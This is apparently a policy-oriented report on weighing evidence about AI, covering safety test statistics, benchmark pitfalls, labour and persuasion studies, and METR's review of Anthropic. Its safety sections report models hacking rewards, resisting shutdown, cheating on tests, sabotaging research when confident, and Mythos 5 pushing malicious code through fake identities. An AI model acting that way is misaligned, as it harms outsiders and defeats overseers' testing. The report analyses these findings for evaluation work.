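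| Strategic deception (creating false beliefs to achieve something) | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues conclude that loss of control is "weakly plausible" overall. This phrase describes the direction and quality of the evidence and does not estimate a probability, so an official who reads it as "unlikely" has misunderstood it. The researchers also did not combine the eight properties into one score, because there is no validated model of how they would act together.

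The experiments on reward hacking and self-preservation show why the grades are low. In one, researchers trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some models then rewrote their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in less than 1% of cases, but further training did not eliminate it. Nobody knows whether the behaviour would appear without such an artificial series of tasks. In another experiment, 16 models faced being shut down and could preserve their goal only by doing something harmful. A model that chose the harmful act may have been protecting itself or just solving the problem it was given.

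External validity was the weakest of the three. Across the 25 pairs, the raters found construct validity reasonable seven times, content validity once and external validity never. If every study had been reasonable on external validity, the same rules would have raised the verdicts on agency and reward hacking to "highly plausible" with no change in the experimental results.

The grading is fairly rough. All three raters agreed on 60% of the 75 ratings, and two of the three agreed on nearly all the rest. Fleiss' kappa, the usual statistic for agreement beyond chance, is only 0.24. Uuk and colleagues explain that kappa is misleadingly low when most ratings fall in one category, and a measure designed for such cases gives 0.67. Their explanation is reasonable, but 78.7% of the individual ratings were "proceed with caution", so the scale did not separate good studies from mediocre ones very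 well. The raters could also see AI-written assessments of the studies, which may have made them agree more.

Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results. That would have made the evidence look stronger, yet it was still judged weak. A bigger problem is that the studies covered only models available up to mid-2025. The verdict against situational awareness is probably the most out of date, since later testers report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

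Uuk and colleagues suggest that responsible researchers may never achieve high external validity when testing for the most dangerous properties. A fully realistic test of autonomous replication, for example, would give a model an open internet connection, money for servers, and a real chance to copy itself beyond the tester's reach. If the model succeeded, the test would have caused the harm it was meant to measure. Researchers use isolated networks and simulated servers instead, so a critic can always object that the model might act differently in the real world. Weak external validity therefore can't count as evidence that the danger is absent.

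It can't count as evidence that the danger is real either. Uuk and colleagues cite a paper by Christopher Summerfield and others that compares research on AI "scheming" with the ape-language studies of the 1970s. Those studies suggest how easily researchers can read human-like strategy into behaviour that has a simpler explanation. Even where full realism is impossible, researchers can address this objection by using better controls and testing the simpler explanations directly.

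### What a clean result rules out

Many safety tests find no failures at all, which is easy to mistake for a failure rate of zero. Suppose that a model fails with probability *p* on each run, and that the runs are independent. The chance of getting *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

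(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. A model that fails in 1% of runs would still pass a 300-run test about one time in twenty.

Showing that failures are very rare takes far more test runs. To show that a model fails less than once in 100,000 runs, a tester needs about 300,000 runs without a failure. Even at one failure per 100,000, a billion conversations would produce 10,000 failures. If a tester has only 300 runs without a failure, the same billion conversations could produce up to 10 million.

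A frontier developer can afford 300,000 one-hour test runs, which would cost $1.2 million at the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid for their research agents. It is harder to write enough different scenarios. If 300 runs consist of 30 scenarios repeated ten times each, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the tester has only 30 independent results, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 10%.

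The formula also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would in use. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether three Anthropic models would sabotage safety research and found no sabotage. However, AISI warned that its method might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when it is confident of success. Running the same test more times would not fix this weakness.

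### How tests mislead

A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. When the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hard mathematics benchmark, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch had declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. A saturated test still shows that a model has reached a certain level, but it doesn't measure how far the model exceeds that level.

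Saturation is a particular problem for tests of dangerous capabilities. When a model fails such a test, its developer can argue that it lacks the capability. Once models pass, the developer can't rule out the danger and needs a harder test to find out how serious it is.

The set-up of a test can affect the score as much as the model does. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test on which frontier models scored below 1% at its launch in March 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results from the test's organiser, ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard set-up, so Astra looks better or worse than Fable depending on which Astra score a reader uses.

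Both of Astra's scores are correct. The standard set-up is fairer for comparing models, while the adapted one better shows the most Astra can do. A regulator worried about misuse should usually want the higher score, because a determined user will also look for the best set-up. A score isn't much use for either purpose unless the set-up is reported with it.

A high score may also reflect memorised answers. Models learn from huge amounts of text, which may include the test questions, and Bean and colleagues think this contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. When other researchers gave models new questions similar to those in GSM8K, scores dropped significantly. Uuk and colleagues point out that contamination also affects safety research, since a model may seem to know it is being tested only because it remembers questions from a public benchmark. Testers can keep some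 questions secret or generate new ones, though an AI agent with internet access may look up the answers. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists online searches for solutions among the common ways models cheated on AISI's cybersecurity tests.

In those tests a model searches for a hidden piece of data within set limits, and AISI counts it as cheating if the model goes outside them or does something the rules prohibit. AISI ran each model 475 times, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. If the runs were independent, each rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7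 probably isn't. The rates are lower bounds, because AISI used an automated monitor that may have missed some cheating.

Models can differ far more than this. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 with results from 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The two Google models are almost 55 percentage points apart, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about another, even from the same developer. AISI likewise concluded that cheating depends substantially on how a developer trains a model, not just on how capable it is.

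An OpenAI model did best in Gray Swan's tests, while OpenAI's earlier models cheated more often than Claude Opus 4.7 in AISI's tests. OpenAI may have improved its training, or Gray Swan and AISI may be measuring different behaviour under the same name. An official would need to compare their definitions and scenarios before quoting either ranking.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is in a test, makes all of these results harder to interpret. In one set of tests, AISI checked whether models would continue an attempt to sabotage research. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 never did, which may reflect better training or a better ability to recognise the test. AISI advises caution with the results because evaluation awareness is increasing and the tests cover only some kinds of misbehaviour.

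### What a realistic test adds

In July 2026, AISI compared two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure cyber skills by running seven models on them a total of 122 times. To see the most that the models could do, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents in 10 of the runs took actions against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

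AISI was measuring cyber skills, not testing for deception, and it discovered the behaviour only because its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. A scripted test would probably have missed it, because such a test can find only the kinds of behaviour its author thought to include. AISI also had not told the model to deceive, so the incident avoids a common objection to research on deception.

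The incident is much weaker evidence of how often this would happen. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) included such actions. With so few runs, the underlying rate under the same conditions could be from about 11% to 35%. Even that range assumes the runs were independent, which they weren't, because later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left behind.

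The July runs are even weaker evidence for comparing models. GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. A model with a 28% chance of taking such actions in each run would still have about a 5% chance of taking none in nine runs. These runs alone can't show that the five models were safer than Mythos 5.

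The set-up also limits what the incident shows about ordinary use. The public doesn't get these models with the filters off. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules, and AISI had not explicitly told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But some agents acted this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

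In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported follow-up experiments in simulated versions of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar but less prominent problems.

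In July, Mythos 5 seems at times to have treated real people as part of a test and behaved worse. Researchers usually worry about the reverse, that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in use. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat behaviour like Mythos 5's as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, and not to dismiss it on the grounds that the model thought nobody would get hurt. Their advice seems right, because a model that wrongly decides its surroundings are fake during a test could make the same mistake in use.

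Anthropic investigated the incident itself in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the newer models improved because of their training or because they realised they were in a test. Running the same simulation again would not settle this, because the newer models would be expected to behave well in either case.

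AISI has since decided to stop allowing internet access by default and to require evaluators to justify it each time. It is also adding tighter network controls and live monitoring. These changes should protect outsiders. AISI also wants to keep its tests realistic, but a model that finds most of the internet blocked has one more clue that it is being tested.

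## Judging evidence of AI's effects in the world

Even a realistic test only shows what a model does when a tester gives it a task. A labour ministry wants to know whether AI is reducing employment among young people, which also depends on how employers use it. The effect of AI is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Randomised trials approximate the missing outcome by assigning access to AI at random and comparing the groups. Observational studies instead use people who happened to have less exposure to AI as the comparison. Usage logs and incident reports offer no such comparison, so they can rarely establish an effect, but they can show things the other methods miss.

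### Randomised trials

In early 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, paid 16 experienced software developers to work on open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed for each one. When it was, the developers mostly used a code editor called Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, measured the effect over 246 tasks as:

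(average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

In the trial, AI increased the time developers took by an estimated 19%, after adjusting for task difficulty. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The coin flip prevented developers from saving AI for the tasks it suited best. Becker and colleagues also fixed the list of tasks in advance, whereas earlier field studies had counted lines of code or changes submitted, both of which AI can increase without anyone getting more done.

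The result is now dated. It came from 16 people working on code they knew very well, with tools that are almost two years old, and the margin of error ran from 2% to 39% slower. The gap between how much time people believed they saved and what was measured may stay relevant for longer, because many claims about AI's benefits rest on asking users how much time they save. METR (2026) still uses surveys, but calls them a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence. The main flaw is that people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities.

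METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had made the returning developers 18% faster and the new recruits 4% faster. Both margins of error included no effect at all. METR considers these figures very weak evidence because the experiment had become hard to run:

- More developers refused to take part, since they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.
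- Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.
- Some participants were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI.
- Developers who used AI agents often did other work while the agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

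The first two problems removed the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than it measured. The first trial may have had a milder version of the same bias. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant describes not submitting tasks that felt too important or daunting to attempt without AI.

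METR is considering fixed tasks, higher pay for participants, and shorter, more intensive experiments. But once people depend on a technology, it is hard to find anyone willing to go without it. A government that wants to compare staff working with and without AI, in tax offices for example, should therefore run the trial before most of them have adopted it.

Officials should also check summaries of trials against the originals. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the estimate for METR's returning developers as "essentially unchanged". The estimate went from 19% slower to 18% faster. METR reports time saved as a negative number, and the review seems to have overlooked the minus sign.

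### When a trial finds no difference

An uplift study is an experiment that compares what people achieve with and without AI help. Developers and governments especially want uplift studies in biology, because they worry that AI could help a novice make a weapon. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public one in a physical laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models with their safety filters off. The participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

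Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This doesn't show that AI was useless, because nine successes are too few to measure its effect precisely. The data are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but the tasks were much harder than they expected. They calculated that a trial with so few successes would have only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

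Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large average benefit to novices from mid-2025 models, but it does not rule out a moderate one. It provides little evidence about more skilled people or later models.

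The control group had the internet, so the trial measured marginal risk, the risk an AI system adds beyond existing tools. Comparing AI with no help at all would have produced a more alarming figure that was less useful for policy.

### Persuasion in an experiment and in daily life

A trial can also measure a real effect under conditions that seldom occur. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 19,000 conversations and found that AI changed people's minds more reliably than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. AI was also nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising money for charity. But researchers arrange the conversations in such experiments, while in ordinary use the subject has to come up before a chatbot can persuade anyone.

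Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much a chatbot can covertly change political views in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion, while the others used an ordinary version. At the end, some of the people who had used the ordinary version had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

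The covert version moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views vary), and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on the policy, the covert version would shift the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The margin of error for the covert version runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so its true effect may be zero.

Basic income rarely came up. After five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. If the covert version affected only the other 60%, its effect on them was 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.057. This is less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so the rarity of the subject can't be the whole explanation. A passing remark is also a weaker argument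 than a conversation devoted to the subject.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracies. This seems right for chatbots that people open for their own purposes, though the contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, and such effects fade. In a side experiment about social media, an effect fell from 0.168 to 0.101 in three weeks. The researchers also tested only one policy, and they didn't test campaigns that use AI to contact voters directly, whose conditions would be closer to those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

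Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies. That fits the trial's result, but a successful covert campaign might leave little evidence.

### Young workers in America and Denmark

A government cannot randomly assign AI to half its labour market, so economists compare groups that already differ. The results of the two best-known studies appear to conflict.

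*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. It ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how far a language model could do the tasks involved. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of this age group in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

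The same calculation gave 15% with data to July 2025. Earlier versions of the paper used a different method that adjusted for events at each firm, and gave 13% and then 16%, the figure in Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025). Quoting any of these figures accurately requires giving its date and method.

Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms grew by about 6%. The gap among young workers came from reduced hiring, so it isn't evidence of mass layoffs.

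Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the gap without claiming that AI caused it, and they report several reasons for doubt. When they compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, the difference among young workers was 18 percentage points. It fell to 9 after they allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation. It is unclear which figure is better, because something else may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that people learn at university.

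Exposed occupations had also boomed early in the pandemic and lost those gains by November 2022, so the two groups were already moving differently before ChatGPT came out. For 2022 to 2024, the difference was about 2 points in a national survey, compared with 13 in the payroll data, although changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey make this comparison difficult.

Other findings favour AI as a cause. The gap kept growing after interest rates peaked, and allowing for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates barely changed it. Employment fell most in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where AI mainly helps people do them.

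In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change among adopters − change among non-adopters

Subtracting earlier differences in earnings matters because people who use chatbots already differed from those who don't. Workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than workers who were not encouraged and did not use chatbots, but that was also true before chatbots existed. Without the subtraction, the whole 9% would have looked like an effect of AI. With it, the effect on earnings was close to zero two years after ChatGPT's release, and the data rule out an average effect above 2%.

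The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) treats the contrast between the two countries as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That may be true, but these studies are weak evidence for it. Humlum and Vestergaard found that employment of young workers had also declined in exposed occupations in Denmark, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't. The two studies compared different things, so both can be right.

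There are at least three ways to reconcile them. The first is that something other than AI has reduced junior hiring in these occupations. If so, the decline should be about the same at firms that use AI and firms that don't, which is what the Danish data show.

Employers may instead be hiring fewer juniors because they expect AI to do the work, whether or not they have adopted it yet. AI would then be the cause, but comparing adopters with non-adopters would not show the effect because both groups would have cut junior hiring. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that this would push their estimates towards zero. Researchers could check for this by asking firms that don't use AI why they have cut junior hiring.

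Timing could also explain the difference. The Danish data end in December 2024, when most workers who used AI were using chatbots, while the American data run to June 2026 and so include the spread of agents. Researchers could test this by extending the Danish records to 2026. If young people's employment has since fallen faster at firms that adopted AI than at other firms, the Danish result was accurate through 2024 but is now out of date.

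The most useful study would follow firms' AI use and their workers' ages in the same data up to the present. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't do this because firms are anonymous in ADP's records. The closest they came was comparing states. The decline was sharpest where people use Claude most, but those states differ from the others in many ways. A country with good employment records could do better by adding a few questions about AI to a survey it already runs.

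The Danish study also shows that researchers can present the same finding in different ways. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, said its results challenged "narratives of imminent disruption". The 2026 version reports the same near-zero effects, but emphasises that employers are reorganising work before any change appears in pay. A minister who read only the two titles might think the evidence had changed.

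### Usage logs

Logs record what people do with an AI system, which people often can't report accurately. In the persuasion trial, logs showed how rarely the subject came up. Without them, nobody could have explained why the effect was so small. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a summary of Claude conversations to separate occupations where people hand tasks to AI from those where they work alongside it.

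A log doesn't show what the person would have done without AI, and it may omit what happened afterwards. The *Vibe Coding* review cites an internal Anthropic study in which engineers completed more code changes per day, and notes that this measures the volume of output, not productivity in the strict sense. It also describes records covering 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that collects data on software teams. Individual developers kept their gains, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster, and a log of the coding alone would not have shown that growth.

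Each AI company has usage data only for its own users, and nobody keeps a central log for models that people download and run themselves. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says there is no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy, so different developers' figures may not be comparable.

### Counting incidents

One confirmed incident is enough to disprove a claim that something can't happen, and a careful investigation can show how it happened. Working out how often it happens is much harder. The number of incidents that reach a database is roughly:

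uses of AI × share of uses that cause harm × share of harms that someone reports

A regulator mostly wants to know how likely each use of AI is to cause harm. If reports of harm double, AI may have become more dangerous, twice as many people may be using it, or people may have become better at noticing and reporting harm. More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, so reports could rise even while each use becomes safer. A new legal duty to report would also make the count jump in its first year.

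The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points to two independent databases of AI incidents, one at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They are useful for discovering kinds of harm that nobody had thought to test for, but they can't show how often AI causes harm, because people don't file reports when it works properly.

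Counts also depend on what counts as one incident. When AI agents attacked outsiders during the AI Security Institute's tests in July 2026, a database could have recorded one incident, ten for the ten runs involved, or one for each person and organisation affected. The institute knew it had done 122 runs, so it could calculate a rate of about 8% for those unusual conditions. No public database has the total number of uses needed to calculate a similar rate for ordinary use.

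The cause may also be uncertain. The panel notes that several severe mental health incidents, including deaths, have been linked to chatbots that reinforce whatever a user already believes. These cases deserve investigation, but among a billion users, some would have had a crisis anyway. To learn whether chatbots raise the risk, researchers would need to compare heavy users with similar people who use them less, or examine individual conversations and medical histories in detail.

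Reports of cyberattacks in autumn 2026 had all of these problems. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, or fewer than seven a day. A rise this steep probably reflects a real increase in breaches. Many are thought to involve AI, but the figure covers every breach, whatever tools the attacker used, so it doesn't show how many did.

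Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). This can't be combined with Japan's figure to show an international trend, because Japan's figure covered all breaches. The British agency also said that the attacks were not new in kind and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen, so a government can act on that advice without knowing the rate of attacks.

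### How quickly the evidence goes out of date

Every study of AI describes the systems that people were using when the researchers collected their data. The delay before publication varies a great deal:

| Subject | AI in use | End of data | Publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced developers | Mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2025 | July 2025 | 1 month |
| Novices in a laboratory | Leading models of mid-2025 | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 months |
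| Danish workers | Chatbots available by late 2024 | December 2024 | March 2026 (latest version) | 15 months |
| Young American workers | Whatever employers used | June 2026 | August 2026 | 2 months |
| Covert persuasion | DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 | October 2026 | November 2026 | 2 months |

The laboratory trial shows how many models can appear between the start of a study and the time someone reads it. Hong and colleagues registered their design before the trial began on 26 June 2025, when Anthropic's most capable public model was Claude Opus 4. Participants gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August and to Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. By the time the paper came out on 18 February 2026, Anthropic had also released Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Someone who reads the paper in December 2026 also has to allow for Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. That makes at least six Opus releases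 since the trial began, and other companies have released models just as often.

If a study finds that an AI model gave novices substantial help, newer models probably would too, unless their developers had added safeguards. A finding of no measurable help is much weaker evidence about later models, so a government should put an expiry date on any reassuring result and decide in advance who will repeat the study.

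Repeating a study is much cheaper if the researchers keep their equipment and methods in place. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now update their main figures every month. Trials are harder to repeat because each one needs new participants, but a funder could pay for a series from the start instead of waiting for each result before commissioning the next.

### Gaps in the evidence

For some effects, the existing research does not support a confident conclusion. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that most evidence on AI's impacts comes from rich, English-speaking settings, and that economic studies focus on advanced economies, large firms and formal jobs. A government whose citizens mostly work in small or informal businesses therefore has almost no relevant evidence, and it cannot safely rely on either the American or the Danish result.

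The panel is also tentative about inequality. AI may narrow the gap between skilled and unskilled people doing the same task but widen the gaps between firms, between countries, and between workers and the owners of capital. A trial of individual workers could detect only the first of these effects.

Evidence about AI agents is also limited. The panel says that methods for assessing how agents affect their surroundings are underdeveloped, and warns that many agents acting together could fail in ways that tests of a single agent would not reveal.

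Governments also know little about how well their own AI policies work. Dozens of instruments for governing AI are already in use, but the panel finds that governments rarely measure whether these are effective in practice.

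## Getting evidence that companies hold

AI developers already have some of the evidence about AI that governments and other outsiders lack. A government that wants this evidence has to either persuade developers to share it or pass a law that requires them to.

### What developers know

A developer has unpublished test results, incident records and its training data, so it can check whether the training data included a benchmark's answers. It can also see how people use its products, while outsiders see only the summaries it chooses to release.

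METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* gives some idea of how much evidence companies keep private. For a risk report in February 2026, Anthropic relied on private tests of its models' research ability, internal monitoring for signs that its research was speeding up, and a survey of how staff used the models. The public report only summarised the results.

A company's strongest model may be one that nobody can buy. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes an unreleased "Model 2". The blogger Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. It was only about a month of progress ahead on a general index of ability. An official who followed product launches would not have known about the model, and the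 general index alone would not have shown how useful it was for building other models.

### What each kind of access can show

An examiner who can only send queries to a model sees what a customer sees. This access can prove that the model can do something or that it sometimes fails, but not that it lacks an ability, because a better set-up might reveal the ability or the developer's safeguards may be hiding it.

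Developers can make queries more informative by switching off those safeguards or by showing the examiner the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models with access to their chains of thought, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. An examiner can then see, for instance, that a model behaved well after writing that it was probably in a test. But a model may omit from its chain of thought something that affected its answer.

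An examiner who has a model's weights can train it further to find out what someone who stole them could get it to do. The examiner can also study the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. If certain activations reliably appear when the model recognises a test, and it starts to misbehave when researchers suppress them, its earlier good behaviour probably depended on knowing it was being watched. Experiments like this could help settle whether newer Claude models behave better because of their training or because they recognise tests. If the model's behaviour doesn't change, though, the researchers may have suppressed the wrong activations.

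From documents and interviews, an examiner can learn things like what the company tried and abandoned, whether it published only its best results, and how fast its research is moving. The examiner depends on what staff wrote down and what the company agrees to show. Access to records doesn't necessarily come with other kinds of access. In its autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR saw confidential records of unreleased models but neither requested nor received a chance to try the models.

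### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR investigated whether AI was speeding up AI development, which would leave governments less time to respond to each new generation of models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on this from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

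Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for internal models, data on training and computing power, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version.

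Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They said 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not have surprised them.

The published part of the case rests mainly on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on it at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. That range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most versions fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks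 than its competitors' are.

The cause is harder to establish than the speed. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which is sensible because the developers in its 2025 trial judged their own speed so badly.

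METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to say when its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they still have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it.

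METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

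The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy set the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress at a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but also thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public wording was defensible, but it hid how close the company was to its own limit.

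METR (2026) had been more critical of the February report. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey was small and its questions were too coarse to show much about the level of risk.

### What the public version supports

A government that reads only the public version can conclude that Anthropic's progress has probably sped up, since every estimate is above 1. It can't confirm the doubling, because the published data are compatible with 1.1 and most of the evidence that persuaded METR of a higher figure is redacted.

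There is some reason to trust METR, because it criticised two of Anthropic's reports while depending on the company for access. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is weaker support because Anthropic is preparing to go public, and investors may like to hear that its research is speeding up.

Even with the redactions, the assessment gave outsiders information they could not have found themselves. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump followed by progress at the old rate could explain the released models alone. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible.

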